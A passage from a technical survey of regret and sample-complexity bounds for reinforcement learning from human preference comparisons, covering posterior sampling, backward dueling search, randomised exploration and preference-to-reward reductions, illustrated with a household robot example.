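With comparisons, the learner incurs regret on both $\mathbf x_{i1}$ and $\mathbf x_{i2}$, but only their difference enters the matrix. Novoseller's doctoral thesis, *Online Learning from Human Feedback with Applications to Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2021), shows by counterexample that the corresponding sum can grow in proportion to $N$. Suppose the environment is deterministic and the learner has found the best policy. It runs the policy twice per round and gets two identical trajectories. Their difference is zero, so the matrix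 stops growing and the terms of the sum stop shrinking.

With a single feature equal to 1 and λ = 1, the ordinary bandit sum after 1,000 rounds is $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{1000}\approx7.5$. In the comparison version, each round adds 2, for a total of 2,000. The proofs multiply this sum by the number of rounds, $N$, and take the square root, so the regret bound would grow in proportion to $N$ and be worthless. The learner's actual regret in these rounds is zero, but the usual method of proof cannot show this.

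### Does the algorithm settle on the best policy?

Novoseller and colleagues first prove *consistency*, meaning that the probability of choosing an optimal policy approaches 1. They begin by showing that the robot never permanently stops visiting any state-action pair it can reach. Suppose it did stop visiting one. It would learn nothing more about that pair's reward, so its draws for that reward would keep varying. In every round, there would be at least a fixed positive probability of drawing a reward so high that the best plan is to visit the pair as often as possible. If the robot can expect to visit the pair once in a 20-step episode, a reward 20 times as high as any other is enough. The robot would eventually return to the pair, which contradicts the assumption. Since it tries every reachable pair infinitely often, its estimated transition probabilities converge to the true ones.

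The argument for the rewards is also by contradiction. Suppose the learner stays uncertain about some combination of rewards that matters for choosing a policy, such as edge minus rug. Then one draw will repeatedly make the edge look very good while the other makes the rug look very good. One resulting policy favors the edge and the other the rug, so their visit counts differ in this respect and the answer is informative about the combination. The information about it therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds, while $\beta^2$ grows only logarithmically. The spread of the draws then shrinks to zero, which contradicts the assumption that the learner stays uncertain.

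There are finitely many deterministic policies, so a gap separates the best value from the next best. Once the sampled models give every policy's value with an error smaller than half this gap, planning in them returns an optimal policy. The result holds with probability $1-\delta$, the probability that the true rewards stay inside the ellipsoid. Novoseller later proved the same result for the logistic link, using a modified sampling distribution.

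### The information ratio

To turn eventual success into a rate, Novoseller and colleagues adapted a method that Russo and Van Roy had developed for bandits with numerical payoffs. It doesn't track the uncertainty about each choice. Instead, it asks how much the learner finds out about the optimal policy $\pi^*$ in return for what it loses. The *information ratio* of round $i$ is

$$\Gamma_i=\frac{(\text{expected loss in round } i)^2}{I_i},$$

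where $I_i$ is the information that the round is expected to provide about $\pi^*$. If the ratio is never above some number $\bar\Gamma$, a round can be costly only if it is also informative.

The learner's total information gain has a limit, namely its initial uncertainty about which policy is optimal. This uncertainty, the entropy of $\pi^*$, is at most $SH\log A$ for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, because there are at most $A^{SH}$ deterministic policies. In the robot's room, with 25 squares, 4 moves and 20 steps, the limit is 1,000 bits. The loss in each round is $\sqrt{\Gamma_iI_i}$, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

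$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sqrt{\Gamma_iI_i}\ \le\ \sqrt{\bar\Gamma N\sum_{i=1}^{N}I_i}\ \le\ \sqrt{\bar\Gamma\,N\,SH\log A}.$$

It remains to bound the ratio. For this, imagine a large table with one row for each policy the robot might run and one column for each policy that might be optimal. Each entry says how much the expected answer would change if the learner ran the row's policy and found out that the column's policy was optimal, weighted by how probable the two policies are. Three facts about the table suffice:

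- The entries on the diagonal add up to the expected loss, because posterior sampling chooses each policy with exactly the probability that it is optimal.
- The information gain is at least twice the sum of all squared entries.
- The utility is a weighted sum of $SA$ visit counts, so the table has a rank of at most $SA$. In other words, at most $SA$ of its rows are independent of one another.

For any square table, the square of the diagonal's sum is at most the rank times the sum of the squared entries. The information ratio is therefore at most $SA/2$. In the robot's room this bound is 50, no matter how many policies there are.

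The calculation covers the loss of one policy while its opponent comes from a fixed distribution. With $T=NH$ time steps, it gives a rate of $S\sqrt{AT\log A/2}$. In the real algorithm the opponent's distribution changes, but consistency implies that it settles down, so the rate still holds in the limit. Doubling it to cover both policies gives the published result,

$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}.$$

### What the rate is worth

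Novoseller explains in her thesis that the proof has a gap, because its two halves apply to different sampling distributions. The consistency argument relies on the factor β, which widens the sampling distribution, but the information argument needs draws from the exact posterior, the distribution that follows from a prior and the answers by Bayes' rule. Since β keeps growing, it adds new uncertainty in every round, and the total information gain has no finite limit.

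Removing β isn't enough to repair this. The normal distribution around a ridge estimate would be an exact posterior if the labels were normally distributed, but they only take the values $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The exact posterior for such labels is

$$p(\mathbf r\mid\text{answers})\ \propto\ p(\mathbf r)\prod_i\bigl(\tfrac12+2y_i\mathbf r^\top\mathbf x_i\bigr),$$

which has no closed form, so the learner would have to approximate it, for example by Markov chain Monte Carlo.

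The thesis accordingly states a weaker result. If the transition probabilities are known, the posterior is exact and the information ratio never exceeds $\bar\Gamma$, the regret after $T$ steps is at most $\sqrt{\bar\Gamma\,TS\log A/2}$. The ratio covers the loss of both policies together. Novoseller does not prove a bound on this ratio, but conjectures one from simulations. In 80 simulated runs with binary preferences, the estimated ratio stayed well below $SA$, but the environments were tiny (one had three states, three actions and two time steps). If the ratio never exceeds $SA$, the regret is at most half the rate published in the original paper, and the bound holds at every $T$ instead of only in the limit.

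Even the original claim is weaker than the formula suggests. It is *asymptotic*, so it holds only in the limit. If we applied the formula to the robot's room anyway, it would give no useful guarantee until about round 277,000. Before then, it allows an average loss above 1 per round, but utilities under a linear link of slope 1 differ by at most ½, so the two policies together can't lose more than 1 in any round. Even a robot choosing its policies at random would stay within the bound.

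The rate is also *Bayesian*, meaning that it describes the average regret over all the environments and utilities possible under the prior, weighted by their probability. An owner with unusual wishes may have much higher regret than this average.

The linear link matters too, because ridge regression treats win frequencies as utility differences. The earlier example compared a gamble that has a 20 per cent chance of returning 10 with a policy that always returns 1. From the logistic win rates of 73 per cent for 1 over 0 and almost 100 per cent for 10 over 1, a linear regression would infer utilities of about 0, 0.23 and 0.73 for returns of 0, 1 and 10. The gamble would then have an estimated value of 0.15 and the safe policy 0.23, so the learner would choose the safe policy, although the gamble has twice its expected return.

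Xu and colleagues also object that the regret rate assumes the estimates of rewards and transitions have converged, which could take time exponential in the horizon $H$. Suppose a robot has two actions at each of 20 steps, and only one sequence of actions leads to the dock. If it acts at random, it finds the dock about once in a million episodes. The consistency proof establishes only that the robot will get there eventually, so it doesn't rule out such a delay.

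The proof doesn't show that the delay occurs, and Xu and colleagues don't prove it either. Dueling Posterior Sampling plans whole routes to states it is uncertain about, which explores much better than acting at random. Novoseller and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Osband, Russo and Van Roy that, for learners that receive numerical rewards, posterior sampling has expected regret of order $HS\sqrt{AT\log(SAT)}$, which is polynomial in the horizon. I therefore think the objection fairly describes what the proof leaves open but is weak evidence about how the algorithm behaves.

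### Duels from the last step backwards

Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by never estimating a utility. They start with a simpler case in which the learner has a simulator and can place the agent in any state. They treat the same square at two time steps as two states, so $S$ is the number of combinations of square and time step, up to 500 in the robot's room. They scale the rewards so that every optimal value is between 0 and 1.

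The algorithm for this case, Preference-based Policy Search, begins with the last time step. In each state that can occur there, it runs a dueling bandit with the actions as arms and keeps the winning action. It then moves one step back. To test an action in a state, it places the agent in that state, takes the action and lets the policy it has already found finish the episode. The person compares two such endings that start from the same state but with different actions. The algorithm again keeps the winning action, and it continues until it reaches the first time step.

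Working backwards keeps the number of arms small. An environment with 20 states and two actions has $2^{20}$ policies, about a million, but the algorithm needs only 20 duels, each between two actions. Ordinary dynamic programming also works backwards, but it stores a numerical value for each state. This algorithm stores only the winning action and runs the policy to get the rest of the episode.

The two endings also start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, so in a deterministic environment the partial return and regret preference models predict the same preferences.

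Small mistakes at many states could still add up. The proof controls them with an identity known as the performance difference lemma:

$$V^*-V^{\hat\pi}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{s_h\sim\pi^*}\Bigl[\,v\bigl(s_h;\ \pi^*_h\text{, then }\hat\pi\bigr)-v\bigl(s_h;\ \hat\pi\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The term for step $h$ is the value lost by taking the learned action there instead of the optimal one, when the learned policy $\hat\pi$ controls the rest of the episode in both cases. The duel at this state tests exactly this difference. If every duel picks an action within $\varepsilon/H$ of the best, the $H$ terms add up to at most $\varepsilon$.

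With $H=5$ and ε = 0.1, each decision may therefore lose at most 0.02. The policy-level assumption translates this into a win rate. If its constant $C_0$ is 0.5, an action that is better by 0.02 may win only 51 per cent of its comparisons. Telling 51 per cent from 50 takes on the order of $1/0.01^2$, or 10,000, comparisons. This is the origin of the factor $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ in the bound. With a dueling-bandit algorithm called OPT-Maximize, which needs strong stochastic transitivity, the total is of order

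$$\frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac S\delta .$$

The worst-case lower bound is of order $SA/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. For $S=20$, $A=2$, $H=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the upper and lower bounds come to 100,000 and 4,000 comparisons before constants and the logarithm, a gap of $H^2=25$ times. Among the omitted factors, $C_0=0.5$ alone multiplies the upper bound by four, and the logarithm is about 6 for $\delta=0.05$.

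### Reaching a state without a simulator

A real robot has to drive to a state before it can test actions there. Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search uses an artificial reward to learn how to get there. For each state in turn, the algorithm defines a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for everything else, and gives this reward to EULER, a standard algorithm for learning from numerical rewards. This requires no human answers, since the robot can check whether it has arrived.

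Whenever the robot reaches the target state, it tries one of the two actions in the current duel and finishes the episode with the policy it has already found. The next time it gets there, it tries the other action. The person then compares the two endings, and the dueling-bandit algorithm chooses the next pair of actions.

Some states are so hard to reach that testing actions there would take too many episodes. The proof ignores every state that no policy reaches with a probability of at least $\varepsilon/(2S)$, which is 0.0025 in the example. Even if the robot always chose the worst action in 20 such states, it would lose at most 0.05 in total. Given enough episodes, EULER reaches every other state at least half as often as the policy most likely to reach that state.

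The person still makes on the order of $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, as with a simulator, but the robot takes many more steps. It may need about a constant times $S/\varepsilon$ episodes for each visit to a state that is just frequent enough to matter, so the number of steps grows with $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^3$.

### Trading comparisons for steps

This version wastes the robot's time because it requires the same accuracy, about $\varepsilon/H$, at every state. A rarely reached state then needs a very large number of episodes, although a mistake there would seldom matter. Xu and colleagues also analyse a version that sets no accuracy target and runs each duel for a fixed number of episodes, which gives more precise answers at states the robot reaches more often. In the example, the permitted loss is 0.005 at a state the robot can always reach and 0.05 at one it can reach in at most 1 per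 cent of episodes, whereas the preset target permits 0.01 at every state.

The version without a target requires a dueling-bandit algorithm that can stop at any time. Xu and colleagues use Beat-the-Mean, which needs the stochastic triangle inequality as well as strong stochastic transitivity. The bound on comparisons rises to the order of $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$, while the main term for steps falls to $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$. Going by these terms, the robot takes fewer steps by a factor of $H/\varepsilon$, but the person answers $S/H$ times as many questions.

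Both step bounds also have a term of order $S^4AH^3/\varepsilon$ times a cubed logarithm. It covers the time EULER takes to learn how to reach each state, and it is large enough to matter. The table gives the sizes of the terms for $S=20$, $A=2$ and $H=5$, without constants or logarithms.

| ε | Version | Comparisons | Steps, main term | Steps, additional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Preset accuracy | 100,000 | 100 million | 400 million |
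| 0.1 | No target | 400,000 | 2 million | 400 million |
| 0.01 | Preset accuracy | 10 million | 100 billion | 4 billion |
| 0.01 | No target | 40 million | 200 million | 4 billion |

At ε = 0.1, quadrupling the number of questions reduces the total steps only from 500 million to 402 million. At ε = 0.01, the saving is substantial only if the cubed logarithm is ignored. With δ = 0.05, the logarithm multiplies the additional term by about 2,100, which makes that term dominate again. The preset version's main term exceeds the additional term only when ε falls to about 0.002. For problems of this size, the bounds therefore give little reason to ask more questions to save steps. They are upper bounds with unspecified constants, so actual learners may behave differently.

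The known lower bound on the number of steps is of order $HSA/\varepsilon^2$, or 20,000 in the example at ε = 0.1. Running hundreds of millions of steps is impractical on a physical household robot but feasible in simulation. The algorithm also has no regret guarantee. While learning, the robot deliberately drives to every state it can reach and tries actions that may turn out badly.

Unlike Dueling Posterior Sampling, the policy search produces a policy but no estimate of the rewards. If the rug becomes more slippery, the learner has no reward estimate to plan with and has to ask the person again. The search also depends entirely on the assumption that the better policy wins more often. When this assumption fails, as it does for the risky policy described earlier, which loses nine comparisons in ten to a worse one, the algorithm keeps the worse action, and every decision at an earlier step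 is based on that mistake.

The 100,000 comparisons in the example amount to 5,000 per state, all between endings that start from that state. If the environment is deterministic, each of the two actions has only one possible ending. When the actions are nearly equal in value, the person may have to judge the same pair of endings thousands of times, and the proof assumes each answer is new evidence.

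## How many comparisons are needed, and do they cost more than rewards?

The policy search of Xu and colleagues has to settle a separate duel in every state. This is unworkable for a robot that navigates by camera, because it hardly ever sees the same image twice. Later analyses describe behaviour by $d$ numerical features, so the learner can also use an answer about one state to learn about similar ones. These analyses also make it possible to compare how much data is needed to learn from comparisons and from rewards. A learner that receives only comparisons can often manage with as few steps in the environment as one that receives rewards, but it also needs human answers, and their number depends heavily on how flat the link function is.

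### Bounds since 2021

Pacchiano and colleagues used features of whole trajectories and a logistic link. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) allowed much broader classes of preference and transition functions, including linear ones. Both algorithms are impractical because they must search an enormous set of policies. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) avoided this search for *linear MDPs*, in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state and action.

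Three later papers extend the theory. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the linear reward but allow any transitions, as long as a standard algorithm can solve the problem once it has a reward function. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, aim only for a good final policy and use answers from a rater with limited knowledge. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, replace linear functions with smooth ones.

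In the table, $N$ is the number of rounds, each with two trajectories and one answer, and $\kappa=1/\alpha$ is the inverse of the slope bound. The rates omit constants and logarithms. Those for Chen and colleagues and for Wu and Sun come from the comparison in Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' paper.

| Work | Setting | Main assumptions | Bound | Efficient to compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | Finitely many states, unknown transitions | Logistic link, trajectory features | Regret $(\sqrt d+H^2+S)\sqrt{dN}+\sqrt{SAHN}$, κ not shown | No |
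| Chen, Zhong and colleagues | Linear special case | Linear preference model | Regret $d\sqrt{HN}$, in win probabilities | No |
| Wu and Sun | Linear MDP | Slope bound | Regret $d^3\sqrt{\kappa N}$ | Yes |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Any transitions | Logistic link, linear reward, a solver for known rewards | Regret $\sqrt{\kappa d^3N}$, or an ε-optimal policy after $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons | Yes, given the solver |
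| Agnihotri and colleagues | Finitely many states, some comparisons collected beforehand | Logistic link, rater with limited knowledge | Loss of the final policy $\sqrt{S^2AH^3/N}$ | Only an approximate version |
| Pavlovic and colleagues | Smooth rewards and transitions | Logistic link, known kernel | Regret $N^{1-c}$, with $c$ between 0 and ½ | Yes |

When regret grows with $\sqrt N$, halving the average loss per round takes four times as many comparisons. The kernel bound is much weaker. A *kernel* measures how similar two state-action pairs are, and the exponent depends on how smooth the functions are and how many dimensions they have:

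$$c=\frac{(b-1)^2}{2b(b+1)},\qquad b=1+\frac{2\nu}{d}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions of the state and action together, and ν measures smoothness. With ν = 2.5 and two dimensions, $c$ is about 0.2, so halving the average loss takes about 33 times as many comparisons, and with ten dimensions it takes a billion times as many. Pavlovic and colleagues thus show that learning eventually succeeds from one bit per round, but their bound guarantees little for a robot arm with ten joint angles. *UBP2* (2026) also reports regret that grows more slowly than $N$ for linear kernels and the very smooth RBF kernel.

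The bounds don't all measure the same loss. Chen, Zhong and colleagues define regret as the margin by which the best policy would win its comparisons. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that this regret is within a constant factor of lost utility if the features and weights are short vectors, but they apply the link function to the policies' expected utilities. When people judge single trajectories and transitions are random, low regret in win probabilities guarantees little about returns, as the earlier examples of risky policies showed.

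The result for a weak rater has a different problem. Agnihotri and colleagues describe a rater by two numbers, one for how consistently the rater picks the trajectory with the higher score, and one for how well the rater knows the true reward weights. The rater scores trajectories using a personal copy of these weights, which contains random errors. The bound falls to zero as $N$ grows, which is hard to reconcile with this model because even unlimited answers reveal only the rater's copy. If that copy has the wrong sign for "crosses the rug", the learner will keep choosing the wrong route however many questions it asks.

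### Optimism and randomised exploration

A learner that always follows its best estimate can get stuck with a mediocre policy. Suppose the answers so far put the edge route's utility between 3 and 4 and the rug route's between 1 and 7. The midpoints are 3.5 and 4, and one unlucky answer could reverse their order. The learner might then always take the edge route and never discover that the rug route has a utility of 6.

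*Optimism* avoids this by judging each policy by the highest utility that is still plausible. The robot takes the rug route because it might be worth 7. If the route is that good, the robot loses nothing. Otherwise the answers will lower the upper limit until the edge looks better. With high probability, the true utility stays inside the plausible range and the optimistic value of the chosen policy is at least $V^*$. The loss in a round is then at most the width of the plausible range for that policy's value, so a large loss is possible only when the learner still has much to learn about the policy.

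Comparisons require a pair of policies. The algorithm of Chen, Zhong and colleagues keeps every policy that could still be the best, and runs the two policies about whose comparison it is most uncertain. In the linear case, this uncertainty is

$$\bigl\|\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi')\bigr\|_{V^{-1}},$$

where $\phi(\pi)$ lists the expected features of a policy's trajectories and the matrix $V$ sums up the comparisons made so far. Finding the pair with the largest value is the step that nobody can compute efficiently. Ordinary planning works backwards from the last step and adds up rewards. But this expression multiplies the features of different steps with each other, so the benefit of crossing the rug now depends on what the robot did earlier, and the backwards calculation fails.

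Randomised exploration gets around the problem. In each round, the algorithm of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues

1. estimates the reward weights from all answers by logistic regression,
2. adds random noise, with more noise where the comparisons have left more uncertainty,
3. passes the noisy weights to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which returns a policy, and
4. compares one trajectory from this policy with one from the previous round's policy.

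The noisy weights assign a reward to every step, so the third step is a standard problem. The proof shows that the noise makes the learner optimistic with at least a fixed probability in each round, which is enough to bound the regret. Dueling Posterior Sampling explores similarly, but its rate holds only on average over a prior and in the limit. The newer bound holds for every utility that satisfies the assumptions and for every $N$.

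The noise has to be about $\sqrt d$ times as large as the plausible range, so the randomised method needs on the order of $d^3$ comparisons for a given accuracy, while an optimistic method would need $d^2$. With six features, as in the delivery game, the randomised method needs six times as many. If utilities differ by up to 5, κ is about 150, and with ε = 0.5 the randomised method's bound is about 130,000 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

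This number counts only the answers, not the steps the solver takes in the environment. The solver runs once per round and may need many steps each time. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also need two variants of their algorithm. The one with the regret bound adds noise to its current estimate, while the one that guarantees a good final policy explores with pure noise and may behave badly until it stops. They leave open whether one algorithm could provide both guarantees.

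### Choosing which questions to ask

Asking a person after every pair of trajectories is impractical because the robot has to wait for each answer. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues therefore let the robot collect pairs until the pairs could increase its information by a fixed factor, and then ask about them all at once. With ten features, 10,000 rounds and trajectory feature vectors of length at most 20, their formula gives an upper bound of about 180 batches. Several people can answer the questions in a batch in parallel.

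The learner also doesn't have to ask about every pair. Suppose a batch contains 50 pairs that trade steps on the rug for steps along the edge, and one pair that trades steps on the rug for waiting at the dock. After a few answers about the rug and the edge, another such question adds little, while the dock pair would give information about a reward that no question has covered yet. The algorithm picks whichever question increases the determinant of $V$ the most, a criterion known as *D-optimal design*. It stops when the chosen questions are as informative as asking about every pair once.

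In simulations of balancing a pole on a cart, with answers computed from the built-in reward, selecting questions this way greatly reduced their number. It can't do so in every problem, because regret of order $\sqrt N$ requires on the order of $N$ comparisons in the worst case, according to a 2023 result by Sekhari and colleagues that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite. The method may also select the same pair several times, so it too relies on independent answers.

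Language-model training may not need deliberate exploration. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies the common case of one prompt and one response, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. A larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under this penalty gives each response between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$ times its original probability. A learner that always acts on its current reward estimate therefore keeps trying every kind of response that the original model would produce, and its regret grows only with $\log N$.

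This regret compares the learner with the best *penalised* policy, which may earn much less than the policy with the highest reward. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the penalty weakens. The version for arbitrary preferences contains a factor of $e^{\eta}$, which is 2.7 for η = 1 and 22,000 for η = 10.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

Most of these papers design a new algorithm for comparisons. Wang and colleagues instead ask whether an existing reward-based algorithm could do the job if something translated people's answers into rewards. They call their translator the Preference-to-Reward Interface. It begins with all the reward functions that are possible at the outset, and with one fixed trajectory $\tau_0$ from a robot that moved at random. Whenever the learning algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory $\tau$, the interface goes through these steps:

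1. If it has labelled $\tau$ before, it returns the same label.
2. Otherwise it computes $r(\tau)-r(\tau_0)$ for every reward function that is still possible. If the results differ by less than a tolerance $2\varepsilon_0$, it returns any one of them, and nobody has to answer a question.
3. If they differ by more, it asks for the comparison between $\tau$ and $\tau_0$ $m$ times and records how often people prefer $\tau$.
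4. It inverts the link function to turn this frequency into a utility difference, and returns that difference as the label.
5. It discards the reward functions whose squared errors on all such labels add up to too much.

Suppose three reward functions remain, and they rate the robot's new route 0.4, 1 and 2 higher than the fixed trajectory. The tolerance is 0.2, so the interface has to ask people to compare the two. If people prefer the new route in 73.1 per cent of their answers, the logistic link gives a difference of 1. The algorithm receives a reward of 1, and only the second reward function remains. The interface can then label later trajectories without asking.

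The labels are relative to $\tau_0$, so they are all off by the same constant, which is harmless when every episode has the same length. The labels also contain small errors, so the theorem requires a learning algorithm that still finds an ε-optimal policy when every reward is wrong by up to $g(\varepsilon)$. For standard algorithms on problems with finitely many states, $g(\varepsilon)$ is of order $\varepsilon/H$, because $H$ errors of that size add up to at most about ε.

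If the original algorithm needs $C$ samples from the environment, the combined one also needs $C$, and the number of comparisons is at most of order

$$\frac{d_R^2}{\alpha^2\,g(\varepsilon)^2},$$

up to logarithms. The number $d_R$ is the *eluder dimension* of the set of reward functions. It limits how often the interface can be surprised, meaning how often reward functions that agree on all earlier trajectories can still disagree about a new one. For rewards that are linear in $d$ features it is roughly $d$. Once the labels have fixed the utility along $d$ independent directions, every further trajectory is a combination of them.

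The number of steps stays the same because the interface never moves the robot. The learning algorithm explores exactly as it would with slightly inaccurate rewards, and the person judges trajectories that the algorithm has produced anyway. The comparisons are therefore all extra work, but the bound on their number doesn't grow with the length of training. It stays the same even if a poor learning algorithm takes ten times as many steps.

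Wang and colleagues contrast this with two simpler schemes. The first, asking about every trajectory, would also leave the number of steps unchanged, but the human would have to answer more questions as training went on. The second, learning the whole reward function first, would require collecting data from everywhere in the environment, which is at least as hard as the original problem.

### How large is the added cost?

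The theorem gives a concrete bound for finitely many states if people compare single moves, such as one move on the rug with one along the edge. With a standard algorithm called UCBVI-BF, the learner needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{episodes}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{H^2S^2A^2}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}\ \text{comparisons}.$$

The robot's room has 25 squares, and the robot has 4 possible moves and 20 steps per episode. For ε = 1, which is 5 per cent of the highest possible return, the first formula gives 800,000 episodes, or 16 million steps. The rewards of two single moves differ by at most 1, and the slope of the logistic function at 1 is 0.197. The second formula therefore gives about 100 million comparisons, so the person would answer about six for every step the robot takes.

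Most of this number comes from the method's generality. The room has only 100 state-action pairs, and estimating each reward separately to within $\varepsilon/H=0.05$ would take on the order of 10,000 answers per pair, or about a million in total. The interface needs 100 times as many because its consistency test adds up the errors of all labels. Each label must therefore be ten times as accurate, and the number of answers grows with the square of the accuracy. Wang and colleagues describe their reductions as having "little to no additional cost", which is therefore accurate for steps but not for human effort.

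They also take what they call a white-box approach, which modifies a learning algorithm from the inside. In each round, their algorithm, P-OMLE, looks for the most optimistic combination of policy, reward function and transition probabilities that still fits the data, without reconstructing numerical labels. It runs the policy, requests one comparison of the resulting trajectory with $\tau_0$, and discards the reward functions that make the answers too improbable. One answer per trajectory is enough because the likelihood combines evidence from different trajectories.

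For comparisons of whole trajectories, the interface with a similar learning algorithm needs on the order of $d_R^3/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons, whereas the part of P-OMLE's bound that concerns the reward is

$$\frac{H^2\,d_R\,\ln|\mathcal R|}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

P-OMLE's bound is linear in $d_R$ instead of cubic, but it also grows with $\log|\mathcal R|$, where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of possible reward functions. For $d$ linear features this logarithm is roughly $d$, so the comparison is between $d^3$ and P-OMLE's $H^2d^2$. With $H = 20$ steps per episode, P-OMLE's bound is lower only if there are more than about 400 features. The bound also has a term for learning the transitions, because P-OMLE uses a comparison in every round, even when only the transitions are still uncertain.

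Asking people to rank several trajectories at once could reduce the number of questions. Under the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to rankings, a ranking of $K$ trajectories contains $K/2$ independent comparisons, and the bound falls by a factor of about $K$ for small $K$. But the interface would have to put several copies of the same two trajectories into one ranking. Wang and colleagues concede that a person is unlikely to rank identical copies independently, so the saving may not occur in practice.

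### The price of a flat link

All these bounds grow as the link gets flatter. The next table gives the logistic slope at the largest possible utility difference and the resulting factors in the bounds, relative to their values at a slope of ¼, which is the slope when the utility difference is zero.

| Largest utility difference | Slope bound α | Increase in 1/α | Increase in 1/α² |
|---|---|---|---|
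| 1 | 0.197 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 38 times | 1,400 times |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 5,500 times | 30 million times |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 120 million times | 15 million billion times |

The interface pays the factor in the last column. Part of it comes from the method of proof. Before dividing by the slope, the interface allows for the same error in every observed frequency. But frequencies near 0 or 1 fluctuate much less than frequencies near one half. The variance of a single answer under the logistic link is $\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$, which is exactly the slope at $x$. The variance of the estimated utility difference after $m$ answers is therefore about

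$$\frac{\sigma'(x)/m}{\sigma'(x)^2}=\frac{1}{m\,\sigma'(x)}.$$

To measure a utility difference with a standard error of 0.1, the learner needs 400 answers if the true difference is 0 and about 15,000, or 38 times as many, if it is 5.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues achieve this better dependence in their 2025 bound, which contains κ where the interface has κ². In the earlier example with six features, a range of 5 and ε = 0.5, the interface's κ² would make the bound about 20 million comparisons instead of 130,000. They avoid the extra κ by using a tighter range of plausible weights, based on how likely the answers are under each set of weights. Their bound still grows exponentially with the range of utilities, because κ grows roughly as $e^{x}$. They note that constructing the range of plausible weights another way removes κ from that step, but κ then reappears in the regret bound.

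Much of the exponential growth in the number of answers needed comes from asking about the wrong pairs. The interface compares every trajectory with one from a robot that moved at random. As the learner improves, its trajectories get further ahead of this reference, so nearly every answer is the same and only the person's rare mistakes reveal the size of the difference. Measuring a difference of 10 with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 88,000 answers. If the robot has also produced nine trajectories in between, each 1 better than the last, comparing each trajectory with the next gives the same accuracy with about 2,000 answers in total. For a difference of 20, intermediate trajectories reduce the number from two billion to about 8,000. The number of answers then grows with the square of the difference instead of exponentially.

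Such trajectories have to exist, though. The earlier problem with a safe outcome and a gamble has none, so the learner has to wait for people's rare mistakes. Problems are easier when the outcome of every choice is certain. If one response to a prompt is better by 10, the learner only has to find out that it is better, not by how much, and that takes a handful of answers.

### Totals without steps, and bits without totals

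A learner that gets only comparisons sees neither the reward for each step nor the numerical total for an episode. To find out which loss matters more, we can study an intermediate case, in which the learner gets only the total reward at the end of each episode.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, show that the first loss is often small. Their bound uses the *coverability* $C$ of the environment. This is the smallest number for which some fixed distribution over states and actions gives each of them at least $1/C$ of the probability that any policy gives it at that step. In the robot's room it is at most 100, the number of state-action pairs. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the learner needs on the order of

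$$\frac{C\,d\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, where $d$ now measures the complexity of the possible reward and value functions. This is about $H$ times as many as a comparable algorithm needs when it sees every reward, or 20 times in the room.

To work out which steps produced the return, the algorithm runs each new policy for the first $h$ steps of an episode and a fixed policy for the rest, for every $h$ from 1 to $H$. It also fits the rewards and the values of states together. Chen, Jia and colleagues prove that a learner may never find a good policy if it takes the more obvious approach of first fitting a reward model to the returns and then exploring optimistically with that model. It can get trapped in a region where it collects no informative data.

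Without step rewards, learning can also take exponentially more episodes. Chen, Jia and colleagues construct problems with just two steps and known transitions in which a learner that sees both rewards needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, while one that sees only their sum needs a number exponential in $d$. The sum is as hard to learn as a reward that is constant unless the action points almost exactly in one unknown direction. The separate rewards would guide the learner towards this direction, but with only the sum it has to search blindly. This doesn't contradict the favourable bound, because coverability must be exponentially large in such problems. Comparisons wouldn't help either, because nearly all trajectories are equally good, so the answers would be random.

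The same paper extends the favourable result to comparisons and obtains the same rate. This rate does not show the second loss, because it leaves out a constant that depends on the steepness of the link. Since returns lie between 0 and 1, the link multiplies their difference by a number β before it applies the logistic curve. With β = 20, the slope at the largest difference is as small as in the last row of the table above, so scaling the returns has only moved the second loss into the constant.

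*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two losses more cleanly. It divides each episode into $m$ segments of equal length. In one version, the learner receives a noisy sum of the rewards in each segment. In the other, it receives one bit per segment, such as "good" or "bad", and the probability of "good" is the logistic function of the segment's reward.

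When the learner observes the sum of rewards in each segment, regret is of order $d\sqrt{HN}$ for any number of segments, and no algorithm can do much better. Observing one total per episode is therefore nearly as good as observing every reward. More segments provide more observations, but each one covers fewer steps and so influences the estimate less, and the two effects cancel.

With bits, the unavoidable regret is of order

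$$e^{Hr_{\max}/(2m)}\,d\sqrt{Nm},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward of a single step. The table gives the part that depends on the segments, for 20 steps and rewards of at most 1.

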